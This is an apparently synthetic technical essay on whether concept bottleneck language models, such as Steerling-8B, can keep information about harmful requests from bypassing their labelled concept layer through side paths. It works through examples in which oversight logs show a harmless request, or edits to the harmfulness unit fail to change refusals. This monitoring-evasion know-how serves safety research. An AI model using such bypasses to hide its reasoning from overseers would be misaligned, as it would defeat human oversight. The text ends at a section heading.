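# Can a supervised concept layer keep safety-relevant information from routing around it?

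## Concept layers and the paths beside them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its output in two steps. It first uses the input to estimate a set of properties that people have named and labelled, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. It then computes the output from those estimates. The middle layer, called the concept layer, has one unit for each labelled concept, so a person can read any estimate and overwrite it if it is wrong.

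Many of these networks also have a side path, meaning any route from input to output that avoids the labelled units. Builders add one because it makes the model more accurate. An overseer may want to use the concept layer to detect harmful requests and control the model's responses to them. But the information that a request is harmful can also affect the response through the side path, which is then called a bypass. Bypasses are hard to rule out because concept labels place few limits on what the rest of the network carries.

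### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present form. Predicting through named attributes was an older idea, used in face and animal recognisers around 2009, but those recognisers lost out to more accurate networks that went straight from pixels to answers. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network can easily be converted by resizing one layer to have one unit per labelled concept and adding a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept.

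Each training example needs three parts: an input x, labels c for the concepts, and a target t, the correct output. One half of the network, g, maps x to concept activations, and the other half, f, maps the activations to an output. The concept loss measures how far g(x) is from c, and the task loss measures how far the output is from t. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses:

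- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true labels c. The halves meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's estimates in place of the true labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) makes explicit, g comes out the same as in independent training and only f differs.
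- Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number the builder picks. As λ goes to zero the result is an ordinary network; as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential model.

On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, all three versions did about as well as an ordinary network (a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, against 0.44). They did worse at sorting photographs into 200 bird species from 112 attributes, where the joint model got 19.9% wrong and the independent model 24.0%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The concept estimates were good, with about 3% error on the bird attributes. When Koh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to find the same attributes inside the ordinary network, the error was 9%, which is a fair argument for building the concepts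 in from the start.

The main attraction, though, was that users could edit the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can replace that activation with the true value and let f recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, which put nearly all the weight on the task, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate, even though the units in its concept layer had the right names.

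### A language model with two labelled units

Suppose a language model has a concept layer with two labelled units, "request is harmful" and "formal tone", and a user writes, "Dear Sir or Madam, kindly explain how I might open my neighbour's front door without a key." Ideally, both units take high values and the model politely refuses. Overwriting "formal tone" with a low value should then keep the refusal but make its wording plainer, while overwriting "request is harmful" with a low value should remove the refusal.

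Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Their chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama3-8B, has four labelled units. Two detect whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and turning up one of the other two pushes the reply towards benign or toxic text. On test data, the chatbot detected toxic queries with 99.96% accuracy, and adjusting the units steered its replies with a success score of 0.91.

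It also has a side path, because two or four units cannot carry everything a model needs to choose the next word. That includes the topic, the grammar, the language and what the previous sentence was about, and nobody has labelled all of it.

### Why the labels are never complete

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call a concept set incomplete when it is not a sufficient statistic for the target, meaning that the input still holds information useful for the task once you know every concept. Their example is a clothing classifier with a concept "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a model with only this concept cannot tell them apart, however well it detects tops. They give three reasons why builders use incomplete sets: annotation is expensive, a short list of concepts gives a shorter explanation, and sometimes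 nobody knows which concepts matter.

Expense may be the hardest of these to overcome. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. Of the 123 papers they surveyed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. Only one of the ten datasets those papers used most consists of text, and it has four concepts, all about restaurant reviews. Using a language model to do the labelling helps only partly. Sun and colleagues calculated that labelling one dataset of 560,000 texts for 476 concepts, with a separate query for each concept in each text, would take more than 266 million queries, and they used a cheaper similarity score instead. A network can also find its own concepts without labels, but people then have to work out what each one means, as Sinha and Zhang (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey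 on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

Accuracy can drop sharply when the labelled concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tests bird classifiers trained with only 22 labelled attributes. An independently trained model without a side path identified the right species 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 reached 73.3%. Language models need unlabelled capacity even with a very long list of concepts. Steerling-8B, from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), was trained with more than 33,000 labelled concepts and still kept unlabelled routes to the output.

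A second, less obvious reason for a side path is that f may be too simple to compute the output from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, observe that builders often keep f very simple, such as a weighted sum, so that people can follow it. Suppose the correct output is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the output, but no weighted sum of them gives it. If a side path supplies the combinations "first but not second" and "second but not first", a weighted sum can give the correct output. So a side path may carry information about the labelled concepts even when the concept set is complete.

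The path beside a concept layer has several names in the literature, including side channel, sidepath, residual, and unsupervised or unknown concepts. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) class models that combine a concept layer with such a path as designs that give up part of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability.

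### Notation, and four terms from probability

Debot and Marra show that the models with side paths share one general form. The input feeds a concept predictor, which produces Ĉ, and a side-path predictor, which produces R. The output is Y = f(Ĉ, R).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the language model |
|---|---|---|
| X | input | the conversation so far |
| C | true concept labels | whether the request is harmful, whether the tone is formal |
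| Ĉ | concept activations | the values of the two labelled units |
| R | side path | everything else that reaches the output |
| Y | the model's output | the probabilities for the next word |
| T | target | the next word in the training text |
| S | safety-relevant variable | whether the request is harmful |

S may be one of the labelled concepts, as it is here, or a fact that nobody has labelled.

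Mutual information, I(A;B), is the average number of bits you learn about B from knowing A. If half of all requests are harmful and the first unit is on for exactly those, the mutual information between the unit and S is one bit.

Two quantities are independent when their mutual information is zero. Tone and harmfulness are independent if harmful requests are formal just as often as harmless ones.

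Conditional mutual information, I(A;B | C), is the information A adds about B once C is known. If R holds an exact copy of the "harmful" unit, I(R;S) is one bit but I(R;S | Ĉ) is zero, since the copy adds nothing to the original. R can also be uninformative alone but informative once Ĉ is known. Suppose R is a coin flip, and the unit is on when either the coin shows heads or the request is harmful, but not both. Neither R nor the unit alone carries any information about S, but together they determine it. This example is contrived, since such a unit would score badly against its labels, but it shows that inspecting a side path in isolation can miss information about S.

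Completeness can also be written in terms of conditional information. Espinosa Zarlenga writes it as I(T;X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the input adds almost nothing about the target once the concepts are known. For the clothing classifier, if the three kinds of top are equally common and the photograph always shows which one it is, the input adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for every garment that is a top. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) lists the same condition, stated as an independence, among the assumptions of concept bottleneck models. This is an assumption about the task, not a fact about the network. In a model without a side path, I(Y;X | Ĉ) is zero whatever the task, because Y depends only on Ĉ. Adding R removes that guarantee.

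An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value, recomputes whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else unchanged. Overwriting "formal tone" with zero is an intervention, but selecting informal requests is not, because those requests differ from the others in many ways besides tone. Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the model's estimate, not on the world. Correcting an estimate of swelling can make the model's arthritis grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis. Likewise, setting "request is harmful" to zero does not make the request less harmful. Someone also has to choose the value to set. For the bird models that take raw scores, Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the unit's values in training, while Sun and colleagues, in their steering tests, set the chosen unit to 100 and the rest to 0.

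### Reading and editing

An overseer wants to read S from the layer, so any information about S that the output depends on should appear in Ĉ. The overseer also wants to edit S there, so that changing the unit changes the behaviour as if the fact itself had changed.

In the example of the letter about the neighbour's door, suppose that R also carries information about the request's harmfulness. The labelled unit might stay low because the wording is so polite, while the output responds to the information in R. The log would then show a harmless request even though the model behaved as if the request were harmful. Or the overseer, having read the letter, might set the low unit high to force a refusal. If f gives more weight to R than to the unit, and R favours answering, the model still explains how to open the door.

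Koh and colleagues described the editing half of this problem in 2020. They wrote that a direct connection from input to output prevents clean intervention on a single concept, because the connection may also use that concept. Later experiments suggest that the problem arises in practice. Debot and Marra compared models' predictions with the side path switched on and off, and found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on it, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the labelled concepts were enough and f was flexible enough to use them.

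Espinosa Zarlenga makes a serious case for side paths. The bird model with 500 unlabelled units was trained with an extra term that rewards correct outputs when the true concepts are filled in. It detected its concepts about as well as the strict model (93.7% against 93.9% on a score where 50% is chance), and its accuracy rose when someone corrected the concepts. The two models also shared, on average, 4.3 of the five inputs that weighed most in identifying a species. Side paths therefore look worthwhile if the alternative is a model that is wrong more than half the time.

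That trade-off was measured on bird data, however, and the measurements show only that the model uses its concepts. An overseer needs to know whether R is free of one particular variable. Debot and Marra point out that a model may respond strongly to corrected concepts while its side path still carries a lot of information about the task. Accuracy is even less helpful. Alshami and colleagues found that researchers still judge most concept bottleneck models by concept and task accuracy alone, and that a model can score high on both while its concept units respond to the wrong part of an image or carry information beyond the concepts they stand for.

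### Whether the data settle what a side path carries

A hidden quantity is identifiable when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer for it, apart from harmless changes such as a new name or scale. For example, converting a temperature reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit is harmless, but mixing it with humidity is not. Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, states in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* that separating mixed representations after training runs into an ambiguity that no method can fully resolve without strong assumptions. Two versions of the language model show how this ambiguity can arise with side paths. In the first, f takes harmfulness only from the labelled unit, and R carries topic and wording. In the second, R also holds a copy of the harmfulness signal, and f averages the copy with the unit. Wherever the copy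 agrees with the unit, the two versions have the same outputs and concept accuracy, so more training data of the same kind won't help distinguish them. They differ once someone overwrites the unit, because only half of the signal changes in the second version.

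## What it would mean for a layer to have no bypass

A side path that holds a copy of the harmfulness signal may do no damage until someone edits the unit. Whether to call it a bypass therefore depends on what the overseer wants to rule out. "No bypass" could mean any of these:

- Absence: the side path carries no information about the labelled concepts taken together, I(R;C) = 0.
- No surplus: once you have read the concept layer, the side path adds nothing about S, I(R;S | Ĉ) = 0.
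- No effect: take two inputs that differ only in S, and give one of them the other's R while leaving its concept activations alone. The output stays the same.

You can check the absence and no-surplus conditions by recording Ĉ, R and the labels over many inputs, without examining f. The no-effect condition constrains f, including how it responds to pairings of Ĉ and R that never occur naturally.

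Requiring absence would rule out some of the information the side path is meant to carry, such as the topic of a question. Suppose questions about locks are harmful more often than questions about gardening. A side path that carries the topic then also carries some information about harmfulness, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

### A copy in the side path

Let S be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is not, with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. Suppose the "request is harmful" unit always equals S, R also contains S, and f depends only on R.

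| S | Unit Ĉ | Side path R | Y = R | Y after flipping the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading works here because the log is correct for every request. R adds nothing to the log, so the no-surplus condition holds, although the absence condition fails by a full bit. Editing does not work. Debot and Marra describe a classifier much like this one, in which a single side neuron holds the answer and the output layer uses only that neuron.

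If f reads the unit instead of R, the first four columns stay the same, but flipping the unit now flips the output. Absence still fails because R still holds its copy, but this no longer matters because f doesn't read R.

### An exclusive-or in the side path

The earlier coin-flip example needed a unit that matched its labels badly, but R can look uninformative about S and still control the refusal even when every unit is accurate. Let K be "formal tone", another fair coin, independent of S, and give the layer an accurate unit for each. The exclusive-or of two bits, written xor, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The side path R holds S xor K, and f computes R xor K, reading K from the tone unit and making no use of the harmfulness unit.

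| S | K | R = S xor K | Y = R xor K | Y after flipping the S unit | Y after flipping the K unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

R is 1 for half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and likewise for formal and informal requests, so I(R;S) and I(R;K) are both zero. Yet Y equals S in every row, and overwriting the S unit does not change Y. Overwriting the tone unit reverses the decision, so the model answers a formal harmful request if that unit is changed to informal.

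The absence condition fails here, but only because it covers the whole label vector. S and K together determine R, so I(R;C) is one bit. The no-surplus condition holds because the layer already has an accurate unit for S. If the builder had labelled only the tone, the no-surplus condition would have failed by a full bit, because R and the tone unit together determine S.

The example is artificial, though a side path that feeds a weighted sum may well carry such combinations.

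Information theorists call one of these patterns common information and the other synergistic information. In the examples from *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025), two copies of a fair coin carry one bit of common information about the coin, and two independent coins carry one bit of synergistic information about their exclusive-or. Researchers disagree about how to divide the information in more complicated cases. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) lists at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus. The no-surplus condition avoids this dispute because I(R;S | Ĉ) is a standard conditional mutual information, which includes both what R adds by itself and what it adds in combination with the units.

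### What reading needs

The information about S available to f splits into two parts:

I(Ĉ,R ; S) = I(Ĉ;S) + I(R;S | Ĉ)

The output depends on the input only through Ĉ and R, so it cannot carry more information about S than the left-hand side. If the no-surplus condition holds, the last term is zero, which gives the reading guarantee that any information about S that reaches the output is also in the concept layer.

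R can be independent of every label and still add information about harm once the concept layer's readings are known. Suppose a tenth of all requests are in Welsh, and the harmfulness unit is accurate on English requests but stays low for every Welsh one because the annotators labelled only English text. Half of the requests in each language are harmful, and R holds nothing but the language. R is then independent of every label. But a low reading means a 9% chance of harm overall and a 50% chance if the request is in Welsh. Given the unit's reading, R adds an average of about 0.14 bits of information about harm per request. A model that answers Welsh requests more cautiously is using information that the log lacks.

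The no-surplus condition also has a gap, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether a unit matches its label. A unit labeled "harmful" that is high for every harmless request and low for every harmful one still carries all the information about whether a request is harmful. So the overseer also has to check the units against their labels. Otherwise, the layer can contain the right information and still mislead whoever reads it.

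### What editing needs

When someone overwrites a concept, the side path normally keeps the value it had, as Kalampalikis and colleagues state explicitly for their design. If x is the original input and x′ differs from it only in S, the model computes f(Ĉ(x′), R(x)) after the edit. If S itself had changed, it would have computed f(Ĉ(x′), R(x′)). If No effect holds, these two are equal, which gives the editing guarantee.

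This holds only if the edit produces the activations that the network would have produced for x′. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* why this can fail. Training makes a unit encode all of its concept but doesn't stop it from also encoding other information about the input. If it does, the concept's value doesn't determine the unit's value, so there is no single right number to write. They push I(Ĉⱼ;X | Cⱼ) towards zero for each unit j, so that the input adds no information about the activation once the label is known. This determines what an edit should write but doesn't limit R.

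Could absence and no surplus together do the job? Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, give a construction that rules this out. It has a labelled concept C and an unlabelled factor U, both fair coins, and the target is C + bU. With b set to 3, it works as follows:

1. The unit Ĉ gets C wrong 10% of the time.
2. The side path holds Ĉ xor U.
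3. f recovers U by combining the side path with the unit, and outputs Ĉ + 3U.

When the unit is wrong, the output is off by 1, so the average squared error is 0.1. If someone corrects the unit, the side path still holds the exclusive-or with the old value, so f recovers the wrong U and the output is off by 3. The average squared error rises to 0.9. Yet R is independent of C and adds nothing about C once you know Ĉ.

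Verghese and colleagues were responding to Espinosa Zarlenga, who had proposed two information conditions for harmless leakage. The first is that the side path carries all the task information that the labels lack, and the second is that each concept's own contribution to the task sits in its own unit. The construction meets the second condition exactly and can come arbitrarily close to meeting the first. Espinosa Zarlenga had also warned that no property of the concept activations alone can make a model editable, because editability also depends on f.

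With these cases, you can find an example where any two of the conditions hold and the remaining one fails:

| Case | Absence | No surplus | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that f reads | fails | holds | fails |
| Copy that f ignores | fails | holds | holds |
| Exclusive-or, both concepts labelled | fails | holds | fails |
| Unit that misses Welsh requests | holds | fails | holds |
| Construction by Verghese and colleagues | holds | holds | fails |

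Real models show milder versions of the editing problem. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers with side paths on sets of 50 attributes, using the same extra loss term as Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in random orders. Correcting all the concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. The damage was usually slight, with the worst point in a sequence adding 0.0054 to the loss on average.

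In ordinary language models, too, a variable that can be read cannot necessarily be controlled. Researchers read a variable with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and try to change it by steering, which means adding a direction to those activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that a direction can predict a concept well merely because it picks up something correlated with the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, although steering along the same direction had no effect at small doses in two settings. In one of these, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose, but it had given none before steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase. Neither result concerns a trained concept layer.

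### When the labels do not determine S

In the cases so far, S had its own unit or could have had one. Suppose instead that the only labels are "asks about locks" and "formal tone", and that S is whether the person means to break into someone else's home. Suppose also that half of the people who ask about locks mean to do this and the rest have lost their keys.

If both units match their labels exactly and encode nothing else, a burglar and a locked-out tenant who write equally formally produce identical activations in them. If the model treats the two differently, the difference must have come through R. Making the units more accurate or purer can't help, because they already match their labels and their purity is what keeps S out of them. Since neither unit encodes S, there is also no unit to overwrite to change it.

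The absence condition doesn't rule out a bypass here, because if S is independent of all the labels, R can hold a perfect copy of S and still satisfy I(R;C) = 0. The no-surplus condition would still rule it out, but it now has to constrain R directly, and checking it requires labels for S or an assumption that replaces them.

An impure layer could contain S by accident. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. The unit may affect the output exactly as predicted even though its name is incomplete. Information about burglary might similarly leak into a "formal tone" unit. The no-surplus condition could then hold, but an overseer would have no reason to look for burglary there.

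### Which inputs the conditions cover

All of these conditions depend on the distribution of inputs. In the exclusive-or case, R was independent of S because half of the requests were formal. If 90% of requests are formal after release, R is the opposite of S 90% of the time, and I(R;S) rises from zero to 0.53 bits even though the network hasn't changed.

Probes have the same problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a readout fitted on one kind of episode failed, while one fitted on a mixture of kinds worked perfectly.

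Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose the unit is right except on one request in ten thousand, where it stays low regardless of S, and R carries S for exactly those requests. The surplus would be less than a thousandth of a bit, which would be hard to tell from zero in any realistic sample. But someone trying to misuse the model could send only requests of that kind.

No effect is also hard to apply because it requires defining which inputs "differ only in S". In a simulated dataset, you can flip one variable and regenerate the input. In text, a harmful request and its harmless version must differ in some words, such as "my neighbour's front door" and "my own front door", and the side path may need those words to produce a sensible answer. Someone therefore has to decide which differences belong to S, and the guarantee covers only pairs that fit that decision. Independence from the labels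 doesn't remove the need for pairs, because R can be independent of every label and still flip whenever S does. This happens if R is S with its sign set by an unlabelled coin flip.

### The Guide Labs definition

Madsen and colleagues define what it takes for a language model to be "inherently interpretable". Their definition concerns attributions, which are scores for how much each concept contributed to an output, and it has five conditions:

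- Nativeness: the scored variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the scores predict how much an edit will change the output, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the scored variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder.

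A model can satisfy all five and still contain a bypass. Suppose a model refuses when a total exceeds 9.5. Units for topic and tone contribute 9, an accurate harmfulness unit contributes 0.01 when it is on, and the side path contributes 1 when the request is harmful. The harmfulness unit is part of the computation and has the right name. Switching it off lowers the total by 0.01, as its score predicts. The named units supply 90% of the total on harmful requests, so the model passes if the required fraction is 0.9. But switching the harmfulness unit on or off never changes whether the model refuses.

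So the definition does not imply "absence" or "no effect". "No surplus" holds in this example because the harmfulness unit is accurate, but it would fail if that unit were removed, even though the five conditions would still hold for the remaining units. The definition would imply "no effect" only if it required labelled units to account for 100% of every prediction, because the side path could then contribute nothing.

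The definition is still useful to an overseer. Agreement means that the overseer can tell from the scores, before anyone edits the harmfulness unit, that doing so will barely change the total. Madsen and colleagues also state explicitly that their guarantee covers particular attribution questions, not the whole model.

Validity comes closest to the problem with editing. A late checkpoint of Steerling-8B recognised its concepts well but could not be steered reliably. When the team added a concept's direction to the hidden states, roughly a third of the concepts, among the less frequent ones, never activated at any strength. The team attributed this to the lack of such edits in training. After further training with these edits, the average score for how strongly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

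But Madsen and colleagues count a concept edit as valid if it keeps to values seen in training, and an edit can do that for the unit while still creating a combination of values that training never produced. In the copy case, the unit takes both 0 and 1 during training, but it is never 0 while the side path is 1 until someone makes the edit.

Coverage as measured is looser than the definition suggests. Steerling-8B scores 0.876, but the score counts concepts the network learned without labels as well as the labelled ones. Removing the remaining unexplained part would raise the score to 1.0 by construction, yet S could still reach the output through an unlabelled concept. The score is also an average over predictions. If one prediction in a hundred involves a harmful request, the score would fall by at most 0.01 even if all of those predictions bypassed the concepts.

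## Side paths in language models that have a concept layer

Steerling-8B, which was designed to meet the five conditions that Madsen and colleagues set out, has several routes around its labelled units. The text generators built by Sun and colleagues also have several, as does Safe Transformer, which has a single labelled unit for safety. The designers included some of these routes on purpose, while others come from the transformer architecture that all three designs use.

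A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called a hidden state. A stack of layers, called the backbone, updates these states, partly through attention, which lets one token's state draw on the states of other tokens. After the last layer, a linear map called the output head turns a hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

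### How Steerling-8B splits the hidden state

The concept module of Steerling-8B sits between the last of its 32 layers and the output head. For each token it takes the hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 labelled concepts. It does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the network forms during training without labels. Each concept has its own vector. The module multiplies every vector by its activation and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the labelled concepts and û for the discovered ones. The output head then receives

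h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Here û and ε together make up the side path R, since no label fixes what either of them carries.

If you substitute the second equation into the first, everything cancels except h. Madsen and colleagues note this identity themselves. As long as nobody intervenes, the output head receives exactly the state it would have received without the module, and it computes the same logits. The module only rewrites each logit as a sum of three terms:

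ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output head's vector for token y. The sum is exact, which is useful for explaining an output, but it places no limit on what h can hold. If h contains three separate traces of a request's harmfulness, all three reach the output head.

If an overseer lowers the activation of "request is harmful" from 0.9 to 0, the module has to keep ε at its old value, because recomputing ε would put back exactly what the edit removed. The head then receives h − 0.9K, where K is the concept's vector. You can calculate the change in every logit in advance, which is why the design does so well on the agreement condition. But the edit only subtracts a multiple of one fixed vector from h, so any other trace of harmfulness remains, whether in û, in ε or in a neighbouring labelled concept.

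An earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), did not include the residual ε. The output head received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to pass through concepts, though not necessarily labelled ones. The released model has the residual because small training runs without it produced clearly less capable models.

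### What training pushes into each part

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its main training objective adds four losses with equal weights:

- The language modelling loss measures how well the model fills in the masked tokens from h̄.
- The concept loss compares the labelled activations with the labels.
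- The reconstruction loss trains û to match h − k̂*, where k̂* is the value k̂ would have if every labelled activation equalled its label.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û.

The labels come from another neural network, which annotated about 11 billion chunks of text. A chunk is a run of sentences, about 150 tokens long in web text, and a label applies to the whole chunk. It marks the concept as present somewhere without giving the place. The concept loss therefore cannot ask for a unit to be on at a particular token. It combines the activations k₁, k₂, … at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

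P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

An activation of 0.03 at each of 100 masked tokens gives P = 0.95, which nearly satisfies the loss even though the activation is low at every token. One activation near 1 and 99 zeros would also satisfy it. In both cases, the unit's activation may be low at the token where the model starts to refuse.

The labels are also positive-only. Ismail and colleagues explain that a missing label means "unknown", not "absent". But the formula for the concept loss pushes a unit towards zero in every chunk that lacks its label, as if the concept were absent. Some labels will be missing by mistake, if only because the annotating network can assign a limited number of concepts to each chunk.

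If the labeller overlooks the harmfulness of a request for burglary advice, the concept loss trains the harmfulness unit to stay low on that text. The reconstruction loss trains û to reproduce whatever remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, including anything the backbone has encoded about the burglary. The labelling error therefore leaves a gap in the log and also trains the side path to carry the missing information.

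The independence loss is meant to keep û from duplicating the labelled concepts. During pretraining, however, both it and the reconstruction loss adjust only the part of the network that computes û, leaving the backbone unchanged. If the independence loss removes a copy of the harmfulness signal from û, the signal is still in h and therefore, by the definition of ε, appears in ε. Madsen and colleagues noticed that the independence loss did not constrain this residual, so they added a penalty on the covariance between ε and k̂ for mid-training, a shorter second stage. When they later tuned the model to follow instructions, their measure of overlap between labelled and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, even with the penalties still in place.

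Some of h has to end up in ε anyway. To save memory, the designers restricted the discovered concepts' vectors to a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. û also lies in that subspace, so it can rarely match its target exactly.

Teacher forcing is also supposed to make the output head rely on the concepts. It replaces k̂ with k̂* on a random share of training steps, which makes it less likely that the language modelling loss will lead the labelled units to encode extra information. The share starts at 100%, falls to 50% in pretraining and reaches zero by the end of mid-training. Training replaces û with h − k̂* in much the same way. But when both are replaced at once, the replacements add up to h, so the output head again gets the full hidden state.

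The other device is residual dropout, which randomly removes some of ε during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the head learns not to depend on it. Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its post announcing the model, that removing ε from the trained model had only a small effect on several general benchmarks. So ε probably contributes little to ordinary tasks. However, the test left û in place, and a signal that matters only for refusals could be lost without lowering a benchmark score much.

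### How attention carries information past the module

The concept module processes each token separately after the last layer, but information moves between tokens earlier, inside the backbone. Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and tokens in a block attend to each other and to all earlier blocks. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the vectors that attention needs from those earlier blocks. These vectors come from the backbone's layers and don't include the concept module's results.

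In the letter about the neighbour's front door, the harmfulness unit may rise at "without a key". But the module's output there affects only the logits for that position, which are not used because the user has already written the next token. When the model generates its reply, it draws on the prompt through attention in layers below the module. An overseer could therefore set the harmfulness unit to zero at every token of the prompt without changing the reply.

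An edit at one token of the reply changes the logits there and perhaps the word that the model outputs, which later tokens can attend to like any other text. But the stored vectors for the prompt don't change, so the next token starts from the same information about the request. To control a reply through the module, the overseer has to make the edit at every position, because attention adds that information to h again each time.

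Information that takes this route still passes through the module, because whatever attention gathers for a token ends up in that token's own h, which the module then splits into k̂, û and ε. If û and ε were always empty, the labelled activations at each reply token would account for everything that reached that token's logits, and No surplus would hold there. This guarantee would not cover the units at the prompt, where an overseer would probably look first.

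Madsen and colleagues' steering method is consistent with this. To strengthen a concept, they add its vector to the backbone's hidden states at every layer from a chosen one upwards, so that other tokens in the block can attend to the altered states. To suppress a concept, they subtract the vector in the same way and also lower the logits of the tokens it favours. These controls act before and after the module, not on the module activations that a person would read.

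### What the contribution score counts

Madsen and colleagues call their coverage score Concept Contribution. For the logit of a token y, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average rose from 0.876 after mid-training to 0.893 after instruction tuning. Guide Labs gave a figure of "over 84%" at the release. It argued that this matters for control because, if predictions really flow through concepts, editing a concept changes the model's behaviour "rather than nudging a side channel while the real work happens elsewhere".

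The score can't support that conclusion. Besides counting the discovered concepts along with the labelled ones, it adds up absolute values, so two large terms that cancel each other count in full. Suppose the model is choosing the first word of its reply, and the terms are as follows:

| First word | Labelled, k̂·W_y | Discovered, û·W_y | Residual, ε·W_y | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
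| "Sorry" | +5 | −5 | +1 | +1 | 0.91 |
| "Sure" | +5 | −5 | −1 | −1 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the concept terms cancel, so the entire net logit comes from the residual, but the score is still (5 + 5)/(5 + 5 + 1), or 0.91. The second row has the same score, although its residual has the opposite sign. Whether the model refuses therefore depends entirely on ε, even though the score attributes 91% of each logit to concepts.

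The same problem can occur without cancellation. If the discovered term were +4 in both rows, the score would be 0.90, but the residual would still determine which of the two words was more likely. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a large term that is the same for every candidate raises the score without affecting the choice.

These numbers are invented, and the logits of Steerling-8B may rarely look like this, but a score of 0.876 doesn't rule it out. A more useful score for an overseer would count only the labelled concepts, keep the signs, and compare the words the model is choosing between.

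### Whether the labelled concepts do any work

A more basic objection, raised by simulus in the LessWrong thread *simulus shortform*, is that training activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The comment compares the design to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people rely on to inspect it.

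Madsen and colleagues weren't answering this comment, but their nativeness condition is relevant to it because it requires the concepts to lie on the computational path to the output. The concepts in Steerling-8B do, because k̂ is a term in every logit and changing an activation shifts the logits by a known amount. The strongest form of the objection is therefore wrong, but a weaker form still holds because the path can include more than the labelled concepts.

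Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also tested how editing concepts affects harmful replies, using the base version of Steerling-8B, before instruction tuning. Without intervention, 80% of prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation led to harmful replies. The team reduced this to 29% by suppressing the concepts that were active in harmful replies, or by copying in the activation pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Fine-tuning a Llama model of the same size on 10,000 corrective examples gave the team a smaller reduction.

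A drop of 51 percentage points would be unlikely if the concepts had no effect. But almost three in ten prompts still got a harmful reply. The side path could be responsible, or the team may have edited the wrong concepts or edited them too weakly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Concept Bottleneck LLMs and the layer trained to forget

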